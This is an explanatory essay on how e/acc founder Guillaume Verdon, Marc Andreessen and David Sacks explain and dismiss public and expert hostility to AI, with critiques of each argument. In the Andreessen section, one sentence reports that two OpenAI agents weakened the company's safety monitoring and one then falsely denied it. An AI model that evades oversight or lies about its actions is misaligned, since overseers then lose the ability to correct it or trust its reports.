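# How accelerationists dismiss the backlash against AI: Andreessen, e/acc and David Sacks

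## What is e/acc, and what does it say about people who want AI slowed?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is an online movement whose followers want people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as they can. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google, launched it with a few others in 2022 under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". He is one of three men whose explanations of the hostility to AI have widely influenced technologists. Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has called the fear of AI a moral panic that some people exploit for gain. David Sacks, an investor whom Donald Trump picked in December 2024 as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, says that wealthy donors and AI companies manufactured the hostility. All three are accelerationists in the sense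 that they want AI built fast, with little or no regulation.

The people they dismiss belong to different groups. AI safety advocacy is organised work by researchers, nonprofits and donors to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Much of its money comes from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Many of these advocates worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. Their organisations have professional staff and real budgets. Even Johnston (2026), who criticises the industry's campaign against them, grants in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public.

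The e/acc argument is mostly about insiders who warn that AI could cause human extinction, so it may not answer the wider backlash, which shows up in polls, protests, election campaigns and local fights over data centers. Aronoff (2026), in *The Big Greedy Data Center Next Door*, reported that residents of Vineland, New Jersey, organised after construction began on a vast facility nearby. A resident can object to the facility without holding any view about human extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likewise separated the public's dislike of AI and data centers from the warnings of Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity this decade. Morgan Stanley analysts, quoted in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), called public pushback a "binding constraint" on data center construction.

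### A joke that acquired a manifesto

Verdon announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. The name is a jab at effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he admits the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. In a group conversation on Twitter in early 2023, recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that he and his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety people, then decided to "troll them a bit".

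Within weeks, on 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine in point form in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Bayeslord is also a pseudonym, for someone other than Verdon. Verdon was about to found Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware around the physics of heat and random fluctuation, and he remembers writing philosophy during what he expected to be his last two weeks of vacation for a decade. The post went viral, and several dozen well-known Silicon Valley figures, including Andreessen, began to align themselves with e/acc.

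In December 2023, the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) revealed that Jezos was Verdon. Verdon told the podcaster Lex Fridman that month that reporters had matched recordings of his voice, searched securities filings and contacted his investors (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Cornered, he confirmed his identity himself. He thought the exposure was wrong because anonymity had let him criticise the big AI companies without their being able to put pressure on him. The exposure also revealed that a leading advocate of more AI was building an AI hardware company. That does not refute his arguments, and he volunteers that he is biased when he praises his own kind of computer. But anyone who wants to discredit safety advocates by pointing to their funding has to apply the same test to accelerationists.

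### From heat to markets

Jezos and bayeslord start from physics. A living thing stays ordered by taking in free energy (energy that can do work) and giving off heat, which raises the entropy, loosely the disorder, of its surroundings. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter steadily driven by outside energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord conclude from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

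The rest of the argument proceeds in stages. On this view, life copies itself because more copies burn more energy, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence does the same work as evolution, but faster, by spotting patterns that lead to resources. People then combine into "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete. Capitalism steers resources towards whichever of these prove useful, so it is itself a form of intelligence, an idea the two writers trace to the philosopher Nick Land. Thinking machines are the next stage. An effective accelerationist's job is to help the process along and so to follow what the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* call the "will of the universe".

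Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations logarithmically by how much energy they can use. In a mid-2026 interview, the physicist Steve Hsu asked him what advice he would give a frightened young scientist. Verdon said to find whatever moves civilisation up the scale fastest and do it.

E/acc does not guarantee humans a place in the future it wants. Its founders profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into other materials in order to reach the stars. They are not quite indifferent to human extinction. Verdon told Fridman that he expected people who augment themselves with AI to coexist with AI that has no biological basis, and The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly backed work on aligning AI with human welfare. But when Hsu asked him about someone for whom nothing could make up for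 the disappearance of humanity, Verdon answered that natural selection had given people this bias, and that one should step back and look at the whole. He said he was "at peace" with every path, including purely synthetic life.

The physics supports less of this than the word "exponentially" suggests. The exponential comes from a result by the chemist Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process run backwards:

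P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat released into surroundings at temperature T, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a change gives off, the less likely it is to reverse. But heat alone doesn't determine which of two futures is more likely, because that also depends on how easily matter can reach each one. A forest fire, for example, releases energy far faster than the forest did, but it is over in a week. Getting from Crooks's equation to venture capital takes several more steps, which the founders make by analogy.

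### What a critic can be

"Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who warns that AI could bring catastrophe, though people often use it for any critic. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is the e/acc insult for anyone who wants AI slowed. Both words fit e/acc's theory that the universe favours acceleration, which implies that anyone who resists has either misunderstood the world or has a hidden motive. Verdon has accused opponents of both.

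In the 2023 Twitter conversation he spoke of a "decel psyop". He said that people who want things slower want to carve up a limited pie from above, which they can do only while the pie stays small, and that slowing down and seeking control "are the same goal". Another speaker, Amjad, added that decels are typically rich people isolated from society. That description does not easily fit the residents of a New Jersey town fighting a construction site.

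The claim that people who fear AI are anxious or neurotic came later and has lasted longer. Verdon told Fridman that estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe reflect biology, because humans evolved to dwell on frightening futures and neurotic people do it all day. In 2026 Hsu asked him what he says at a party to somebody who fears that AI will kill everyone. Verdon replied that he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. He laughed it off, but then agreed with Hsu that most of them do. He also thinks the worry itself is dangerous, because people who obsess over AI doom steer the world towards it. He calls a belief that helps to make itself true a "hyperstition".

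Some of this may accurately describe people in Berkeley, but it has no bearing on whether they are right, since anxious people can notice real dangers. Verdon has a better argument against the estimates, which is that small errors in our knowledge of a chaotic system grow exponentially, so nobody can give a credible probability that the world will end. But this argument would also rule out his claim, in the same interview, that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically".

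The diagnosis also rules out compromise. A union can give up slower automation in return for retraining money, and a town can ask a developer to pay for the new substation. But Verdon called doomerism a "mind virus" in 2026, which treats it as an illness and leaves no demands to negotiate.

By his own account, the abuse is partly a performance. He told his 2026 interviewers that Jezos was an "instrumental character". He thought Twitter's algorithm pushed every opinion towards two extremes, so he took the position farthest from the safety camp to drag the average towards himself. He believed that policy follows opinion, and so saw himself as fighting a "memetic war for real estate in people's minds". Three years earlier he had described e/acc itself as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". It is therefore fair to discount the insults and judge him on the long interviews, though he was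 openly designing a psychological operation while accusing his opponents of running one. In March 2023 the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were "freaking people out" and driving nonprofits to agitate for regulation, a warning that should have worried them on the theory of hyperstition.

### Does it follow that growth is good?

A reader's comment under the founding post makes the obvious objection by imagining that your mother has cancer. Her doctor could treat it, but he explains that the universe wills her to decompose so that her nitrogen and phosphorus can feed younger living things. Nobody would accept this reasoning from a doctor. In the eighteenth century, David Hume made the general point that facts about what happens don't, by themselves, establish what ought to happen. Even if every claim in the founding notes about energy and entropy were true, the argument would still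 need the premise that people should want what the universe tends to produce.

Verdon came closest to replying in the 2026 interview. He told Hsu that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to survive. He argued that effective altruists who try to maximise pleasure are pursuing the signal, which leads to slot machines and drugs. They could instead maximise what it tracks, persistence, which he said physics lets us measure objectively. He said suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics. He answers those who find this inhuman by saying that people once yelled at Galileo too.

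This explains why animals feel pain, but it doesn't show that persistence matters and pain doesn't. Physicists can measure a civilisation's mass as objectively as its energy use, yet nobody proposes to maximise mass. The jab about slot machines is a fair criticism of crude pleasure-maximising, but an opponent can give that up without adopting the Kardashev scale.

His other argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on cosmic values. He told Hsu that his message has always been to "accelerate or die". Those who embrace technology will outcompete those who don't, so anyone who wants a part in the future should join in. This is an appeal to prudence, and it starts from something the listener already wants, so Hume's objection doesn't apply. But it works only if racing ahead improves the listener's chances of surviving, which people who fear extinction deny. The thermodynamics can't settle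 that disagreement, especially when the founders count a world of machines as a success.

Hsu pressed Verdon on this, suggesting that doomers would welcome as much variety and experiment as they could get if somebody cut the risk of the very worst outcomes. Verdon said "you can't make that trade", because breakthroughs and disasters both lie in the tails of the distribution and trimming one tail also trims the other. He relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. But Fisher's populations improve because the failures die and the rest carry on, which can't happen after an accident that kills everyone. Engineers also sometimes reduce the risk of disaster without stopping invention. Airliners, for example, became far safer while people went on inventing new ones.

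### Who ends up holding the machines

Verdon's practical case against regulation does not depend on his cosmology, and it is the part of e/acc that a sceptic should take most seriously. He told Fridman in 2023 that AI rules tend to suit the largest companies, and that if those companies and the government grow too close, they form a "government backed AI cartel" with power over everybody else. Even if the cartel's leaders are decent, a single centre of control attracts people who are not. He wanted a separation of AI and state, with open-source models close enough behind the leading ones that no one could dominate the technology. He said customers would demand independent safety audits without any law. By the time of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), the idea had a slogan, a "Second Amendment for AI", after the constitutional right to bear arms. In 2026 he explained it as a right to own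 computing power, so that no authority can ban AI chips for the public while keeping its own.

Many people who want AI slowed share Verdon's fear of concentrated power but disagree that leaving the market alone prevents it. His own description of the industry gives reason to doubt this. He told Fridman that Nvidia dominates AI chips, that one company in Taiwan is the main manufacturer, and that a single firm makes the most advanced lithography machines, and that somebody could capture any of these companies. AI safety laws did not create those bottlenecks. Verdon's remedy is to invent rival hardware. That bet on his side of the industry may work, but it isn't an argument against rules.

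### Jobs, bills and the public

Neither the founding notes nor the long 2026 interview mentions job losses or electricity bills. Interviewers have brought up the people at the bottom of society, and *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024) includes a segment called "Forgetting Society's Bottom Half". On work, Verdon told Fridman that "a lot of workers" might be AI, and he expected growth and prosperity to make up for it. He wants chips that deliver far more intelligence per watt, but the quantity he wants to maximise is that figure multiplied by civilisation's total wattage. He therefore treats efficiency as a reason to compute more, and his calculation leaves out household bills.

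When Fridman asked whether there was any middle ground between a ban and full speed, Verdon said the market would be cautious on its own, since nobody puts money into things that are bad for them. That argument covers buyers and sellers but not a family living beside a data center, and economists have long treated costs that fall on third parties as the standard case in which markets fail. Verdon also has little faith in voting as a remedy. Fortune (2023) reported him describing billionaires as a kind of "proof-of-stake voting", a cryptocurrency term for systems in which those who hold more coins have more say. In 2026 he called democracy "highly imperfect" and said governments were arguably the worst policymakers, because bad ones so rarely die out.

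His tone has softened since 2023. He now says he wants a synthesis with the doomers, and he gave the 2026 interview at a venue in Berkeley full of them. He accepts that most of them mean well but is suspicious of their bosses. He calls Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a good person who is naive about dishonest people. He used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is needed, perhaps "some regulation" as simple as a central bank setting one interest rate. For now, he still holds that "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works. He believes his side won the first round of public opinion and kept governments from over-regulating AI, but he concedes that opinion may be shifting back.

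## How did Andreessen's 2023 essays explain fear of AI?

Marc Andreessen reaches much the same conclusion as Verdon, but he argues from history and economics rather than physics. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, he says that human intelligence has improved nearly everything people care about, that AI will add to that intelligence, and that building AI is therefore a "moral obligation". He predicts that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor and that even wars will kill fewer people, because commanders will make better decisions. Anyone who believes this has to explain why so many people, including some who build AI, fear it.

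### From panic to cartel

Andreessen starts with history, saying that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people the new thing will destroy the world or society. As evidence he cites Pessimists Archive, which collects old alarms about new inventions. He grants that many technologies have done harm, often the same ones that did great good, so a panic doesn't prove that there is nothing to fear. He objects that panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. But a moral panic is a fear out of proportion to the threat, so identifying one requires first knowing how large the threat is.

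He then says that people are using this panic to demand new laws, and sorts them into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle coined the pair in 1983 to explain bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers welcomed them because they closed legal competitors for a day. Andreessen uses Prohibition as his example. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source software. He adds that a cynic would also apply the term to the academics, activists and journalists whose employers pay them to attack AI.

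The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who posted an annotated copy of the essay, followed one of the links behind that last accusation. He found researchers already employed at Stanford who had looked into AI and reported many benefits along with some causes for concern. Jacobs called the description of them as paid attackers "a plain old lie".

Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. The result is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to control. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, saying that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the effort and are now much larger.

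The banks did grow, but some of that growth came before Congress passed the act. JPMorgan, for instance, bought Washington Mutual in 2008, during the financial crisis. The big banks also lobbied hard against parts of the act, such as its limits on trading for their own profit. A bank can grow despite a rule it opposes, so its size alone doesn't show that it captured the regulator.

### The toaster and the cult

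After sorting his opponents, Andreessen says that attacking their motives isn't enough and that their arguments should be answered on the merits. He even concedes that the Baptists may be right. He offers two arguments against the fear that AI will kill everyone.

One of Andreessen's explanations is that the fear rests on a "category error", meaning that it treats AI as a kind of thing it isn't. He argues that animals have drives because they evolved through a struggle to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than your toaster will. But the worry doesn't depend on AI being alive or wanting anything. A chess program can take your queen without any desire to win. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and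 that one had then falsely denied doing so.

Jacobs doesn't expect AI to kill everyone either, but he noticed that Andreessen says AI has no inner life a few pages after calling it "infinitely compassionate". Andreessen could answer that he only meant AI would behave compassionately, but then he has to allow that it could also behave badly without an inner life.

Andreessen makes a better argument when he asks what testable hypothesis the doomers have, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true, but researchers can test some of the claims it depends on, such as whether a model will deceive the people overseeing it. By 2026 they were doing so regularly.

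He then decides that the Baptists' position is so extreme that he may question their motives after all, and he has three explanations:

- Some are claiming importance by confessing guilt. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." This is meant to explain why people go on building and funding AI while warning about it.
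- Some are "paid to be doomers", since AI safety and AI ethics are now professions.
- Some belong to a cult. He compares the AI risk movement to the apocalyptic sects for which California is famous, and names the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family.

The remark about guilt addresses a real oddity, but there are other explanations for it. A person might build AI because they expect somebody more careless to build it otherwise. The remark also doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton, one of the people the essay links to as warning about AI, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. As for pay, most people who know a dangerous technology well earn their living from it, including the engineers who certify aircraft. The cult comparison might describe how some believers live, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong. Jacobs complained that shouting about cults doesn't answer whether AI will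 kill us. That is a little unfair, because Andreessen had just given two actual arguments, though he gave the cult more space than either of them.

### Four other fears

The rest of the June essay deals with more ordinary worries, including the fear that AI will ruin society. Here Andreessen draws on his experience of the fights over social media moderation. He accepts that every platform needs some limits, but says that once a system for restricting speech exists, governments and activists will always demand more restrictions. He treats "AI alignment" as the new name for this kind of control. Researchers more often use the term for getting AI to do what its makers intend, which is a problem even for people who want no speech rules.

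Andreessen thinks that people who fear for their jobs are making the "lump of labor" mistake of assuming there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He argues that machines cut costs, so prices fall, customers spend what they save on other things, and new businesses hire people to make those things. This is a fair description of the last two centuries. The argument is weakest on hiring, because an AI that can do all the old jobs may be able to do the new ones too. Andreessen replies that the cycle would repeat and make everybody richer still. In his October manifesto, he adds that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology, since even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after the tractor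 arrived, but farmers got rid of most of them.

Andreessen answers the worry about inequality by arguing that the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone, as Elon Musk did when he used sales of an expensive sports car to pay for cheaper models. He blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says government keeps technology out. His argument about selling to everyone shows that most people will probably get to use AI, but not who will own it or earn money from it.

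The only fear about AI that Andreessen shares is that people will misuse it. He says criminals, terrorists and hostile states will find it useful, "no question". He thinks a ban would require a totalitarian state, because anyone can learn to build AI, so he would rely on existing criminal law and on using AI for defence. But he also wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever", and a developer who has released a dangerous model openly can't take it back. He thinks the greatest risk is that China wins the AI race, and he wants America and its allies to build AI as fast as they can.

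### The manifesto's enemies

Four months later, on 16 October, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). It opens with the words "We are being lied to" and continues as a creed, with line after line beginning "We believe". He says he believes in accelerationism, and the first two names on his closing list of "patron saints" are the pseudonyms of e/acc's founders. In June Andreessen had called the other side a cult, but one of his admirers, Max Olson, asked whether the manifesto's ideology was itself "slowly moving toward religion status" when he shared the text with his own readers.

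The manifesto contains a section called "The Enemy". Andreessen writes there that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, "against technology and against life", and he gives twelve names under which it has operated. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Field | Names for the campaign |
|---|---|
| Technology | "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" |
| Environment and growth | "sustainability", "Sustainable Development Goals" (the United Nations' targets), "de-growth", "the limits of growth" |
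| Business | "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism", "risk management" |
| Regulation | "Precautionary Principle" (the idea that a serious possible harm justifies action before there is proof) |

The other enemies Andreessen lists include stagnation, socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture, speech control and the "ivory tower" of credentialed experts. He also names deceleration and depopulation, which he calls a nihilistic wish fashionable among elites.

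Andreessen treats a pension fund that sells its coal shares and a computer scientist who worries about rogue AI as part of the same campaign, but it is hard to see what they have in common. He says that many of the campaign's ideas derive from Communism, but he doesn't say who ran it or how they coordinated it. Risk management is an especially strange thing for him to include, because his own June essay ends with several paragraphs of legal disclaimers from his firm.

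Andreessen insists in the manifesto that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He also writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This implies that people who slow AI are murderers, which is hard to reconcile with his first statement. He also counts the people who die waiting for a useful system but leaves out anyone whom a rushed one might kill. Drug regulators have to weigh both, because delaying a good drug kills patients and so does approving a bad one.

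In his June essay, Andreessen discussed the motives of people who wanted AI regulation in 2023 and gave reasons for thinking them mistaken. By October, he was presenting fear of AI as one part of a sixty-year assault on progress, and he barely argued with it. He also claimed that people who had accepted what he saw as bad ideas suffered from "ressentiment", which he defined as a mix of resentment, bitterness and rage, and that techno-optimists must help them out of their "labyrinth of pain". Like Verdon's question about anxiety disorders, this treats opponents' views as a psychological problem.

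Some readers agreed with the essays. The policy writer James Pethokoukis said in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* (2023) that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, said in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (2023) that he generally agreed with the June essay's view of AI.

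Nuclear power is probably the accelerationists' best evidence. Andreessen calls the failure to build it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have, so people died because countries rejected reactors and kept burning coal. That is a good reason to count the harm done by delay, but it doesn't show that delay always does more harm than going ahead.

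### Warnings that came true

Jacobs's best objection to the June essay was to ask whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a new technology and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive. The archive collects foolish alarms, so it can't show how often warnings turn out to be right. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and he was right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments eventually restricted those gases, and the ozone layer began to recover. Most people then stopped thinking about the problem, which is easy to do when a warning helps prevent a disaster.

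The archive shows that people often misjudge new inventions, which is a reason to distrust a gut feeling about AI. But it can't show whether the current warning is mistaken.

Andreessen's bootlegger argument has a similar limit, because Yandle's model helps predict who will support a rule but not whether the rule is good. Seat belt makers profited when governments made belts compulsory, and the belts still saved lives.

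The model also applies to opponents of regulation, who include both sincere libertarians and investors who stand to profit, and Andreessen may well be both. Fortune (2023) noted on the day the June essay appeared that AI is core to many of the startups he invests in. Thompson told Andreessen he was wary of interviewing venture capitalists because they tend to "talk their book", meaning that they promote what they own. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, wrote that Andreessen presents himself as a champion of small technology companies but has sat on Meta's board for years. Andreessen now advises the president on science and technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).

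A fund invested in many AI companies gives Andreessen a much bigger financial interest than a think tank salary would. As with Verdon's chip company, this doesn't make him wrong.

### What people say and what they do

The 2023 essays are mostly about elites and barely explain why an ordinary voter might dislike AI. Andreessen took up that question in January 2026 in *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, an episode of his firm's podcast, The a16z Show. He went through the old panics again, this time including a 1964 manifesto from prominent academics and public figures who feared that automation would ruin everything. But his tone was milder than in the essays. He said the industry should be "very respectful" of people's fears and had "a real obligation" to explain itself.

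He also made a new argument, that social scientists often get different results when they ask people what they think than when they watch what people do. In polls, he said, American voters are "in a total panic" about AI, but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI." His examples were asking ChatGPT about a rash or a quarrel with a boyfriend, or getting it to finish a report due on Monday morning. He thinks people exaggerate when asked for their opinion and are calmer in what they do, and that what they do will win in the end.

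He is right that behaviour is evidence, and it counts against the idea that most people find AI useless or repulsive. But "all" is too strong. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported that the Pew Research Center found 49% of American adults use chatbots.

Using AI doesn't seem to make people dislike it less, either. Weinberg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, cites Gallup surveys of Generation Z. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who used AI at least rarely went from 79% to 81%, while the share who felt angry about it rose from 22% to 31%.

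It isn't irrational to use AI and still object to it. A choice shows what someone prefers among the options they have, and nobody has the option of living in a country without AI. A copywriter may use ChatGPT because her competitors do, and still wish that none of them had it, just as people who drive to work can sincerely want cleaner air. Voting and turning up at a planning meeting are behaviour too, so they should also count if Andreessen wants to judge people by what they do.

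Andreessen has become blunter about jobs. In March 2026 he told the 20VC podcast that "this entire labor displacement thing is 100% incorrect", according to Angelo (2026), in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*. He said companies had hired too many people after the pandemic, that many big ones were overstaffed by half or more, and that AI gave them a "silver bullet excuse" to cut jobs. There is some truth to this. Jack Dorsey laid off 40% of the staff at the payments company Block in February and said other firms were late to the trend, but he conceded that overhiring explained some of the cuts. Angelo contrasted Andreessen's claim with a forecast from the consultancy Cognizant that AI-related job cuts would pass 500,000 in 2026, more than nine times the previous year's total.

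Andreessen said the cuts couldn't have been due to AI because AI "until December was not actually good enough" to do the jobs in question. That argument applies to the layoffs of 2025, but it may not hold for layoffs after December.

In April Andreessen said that narratives of AI job loss were "all fake", as Common Dreams (2026) reported. The next month Meta, on whose board he sits, cut 8,000 jobs and moved thousands of other workers into AI roles. David George, a partner at Andreessen's firm, had just called the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" in an essay covered by Fortune (2026). By June, in Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), Andreessen was attributing many common fears of technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity.

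That is a harsh verdict on someone whose employer has just told her that AI made her job unnecessary. If Andreessen is right that employers use AI as an excuse, her only mistake was believing her boss. She also learned to fear AI from an executive, not from one of Andreessen's "Baptists".

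## Who does David Sacks say is behind the public's dislike of AI?

David Sacks blames a handful of named donors and one company in particular, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Andreessen had blamed Baptists and bootleggers, types that could fit almost anybody. Sacks made many of his accusations while helping to set the government's AI policy.

Sacks, an early PayPal executive, invests through his firm, Craft Ventures, and cohosts the All-In podcast. As Trump's AI and crypto "czar" he was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 working days in twelve months, according to Coin Insider's *David Sacks Leaves White House Crypto Czar Role for PCAST Co-Chair Position*. He and his firm sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings after his appointment, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*.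 But the White House waived ethics restrictions so that he could keep investments in the industries he oversaw. Lawmakers complained about this in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025) and asked how many days he had served. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, told Michigan Public (2025) that the waivers were "like a presidential pardon in advance". According to Fortune (2025), New York Times reporters examined hundreds of his investments and concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from the job, which Sacks denied.

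Reuters reported that he left the post on 26 March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its members include Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Sacks still advises Trump on AI.

### An "influence operation" about jobs

In June 2025 Barack Obama shared a New York Times article about the jobs AI might destroy, which included a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Sacks told Republicans that this was "part of an influence operation" organised by "Effective Altruist" billionaires with a long history of funding left-wing causes. He said their goal was "Global AI Governance", which he described as a power grab by bureaucrats and international institutions. He added that it was fine to be concerned about AI, but that anyone who repeated these people's claims uncritically might be falling for an "astroturfed campaign".

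Obama had written that it was time to discuss how to get the most from AI while limiting its harms.

Astroturfing means passing off a paid or centrally organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling, so Sacks can't prove it just by showing that somebody paid. A foundation that pays for a report and puts its name on the cover is trying to influence people, but it isn't presenting the report as a spontaneous public reaction.

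It is also odd to blame concern about job losses on donors who mainly worry about existential risk. Around the same time, the All-In hosts themselves discussed the tough job market for new graduates and speculated that AI could eliminate 10% to 20% of white-collar jobs, though they expected startups to create plenty of new ones. Amodei is less hopeful, but disagreeing with them about the labour market isn't evidence of an influence operation.

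Sacks and his co-hosts also accept that AI poses a catastrophic risk. In 2024 Sacks called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, "a potential successor species", and said there was something unsettling about OpenAI's stated mission to build it. On the podcast in 2025, the hosts agreed several times that the existential risk from AI was real. One speaker put the chance that China would win the AI race at 30% and thought an existential disaster was less likely. Someone who holds this view can consistently accuse the donors of exaggerating the danger, but not of inventing it.

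### The Doomer Industrial Complex

Sacks made the fullest version of his case against the donors in a post on X in November 2025. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for the donors and nonprofits (and, in later versions, former Biden officials) who he says manufacture fear of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, set out his evidence, which amounts to the following argument:

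1. A small circle of donors in effective altruism has given more than $1 billion to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI.
2. That money bought a worldwide publicity campaign warning of "Godlike" AI.
3. In China, 83% of people think AI does more good than harm, but only 39% of Americans do.
4. So Americans' distrust of AI isn't organic. The "propaganda money" produced it.

The first premise comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. She counts hundreds of them and traces much of their money to four men: Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She names Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, as "by far" the largest donor. She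 considers the whole "inflated ecosystem" top-down rather than grassroots.

Weiss-Blatt may well be right about where the money comes from, but her billion-dollar total covers research as well as advocacy. Roytburg describes Open Philanthropy as favouring technical work such as alignment research, which mostly produces papers that few voters will read. The total doesn't show how much the donors spent on persuading the public, and the second premise depends on that figure.

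Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that technology had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks". The spokesperson said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. The spokesperson answered the charge that the foundation hates technology, but didn't say whether its grants had changed what Americans think.

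Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a prominent blog about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggested. The groups use similar language, but people who read the same books tend to do that without coordinating. He also pointed out that most people's fears about AI, such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". If the donors spent a billion dollars to make Americans afraid of extinction, the spending had little of its intended effect.

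Sacks could reply that years of talk about killer machines made people more willing to believe every other complaint about AI. That is possible, but the survey he cites measures how people feel in two countries, not what caused those feelings. His conclusion follows only if Americans would have felt more like the Chinese had the donors not given their money.

Adelstein also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it. That is true, but it doesn't rebut Sacks's November post, which was explaining where a belief came from, since people can come to a true belief through advertising.

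*America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks quoted the same two percentages at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. This time he spoke of a "self-inflicted injury" and feared a "fit of pessimism" in which states passed 1,200 different AI laws. He also mentioned Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a halt to data center construction. But Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had called for limits on data centers the month before, and he is unlikely to be backed by left-wing billionaires.

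Sacks says the donors reach conservatives through Humans First, an AI safety group. He has attacked it as a "censorship power play" by which effective altruists hope to turn the right against the AI industry. One member protested that he was both an effective altruist and a conservative, and resented the idea that his conservatism was a disguise.

### The case against Anthropic

Sacks also blames the AI industry itself. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that some fear of AI is appropriate. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

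In this theory, Anthropic is what Andreessen calls a bootlegger, because it is rich enough to follow rules that would put a startup out of business. The theory doesn't depend on philanthropists, and it says Anthropic's executives are motivated by market share, whereas the donors in the November post are motivated by ideology.

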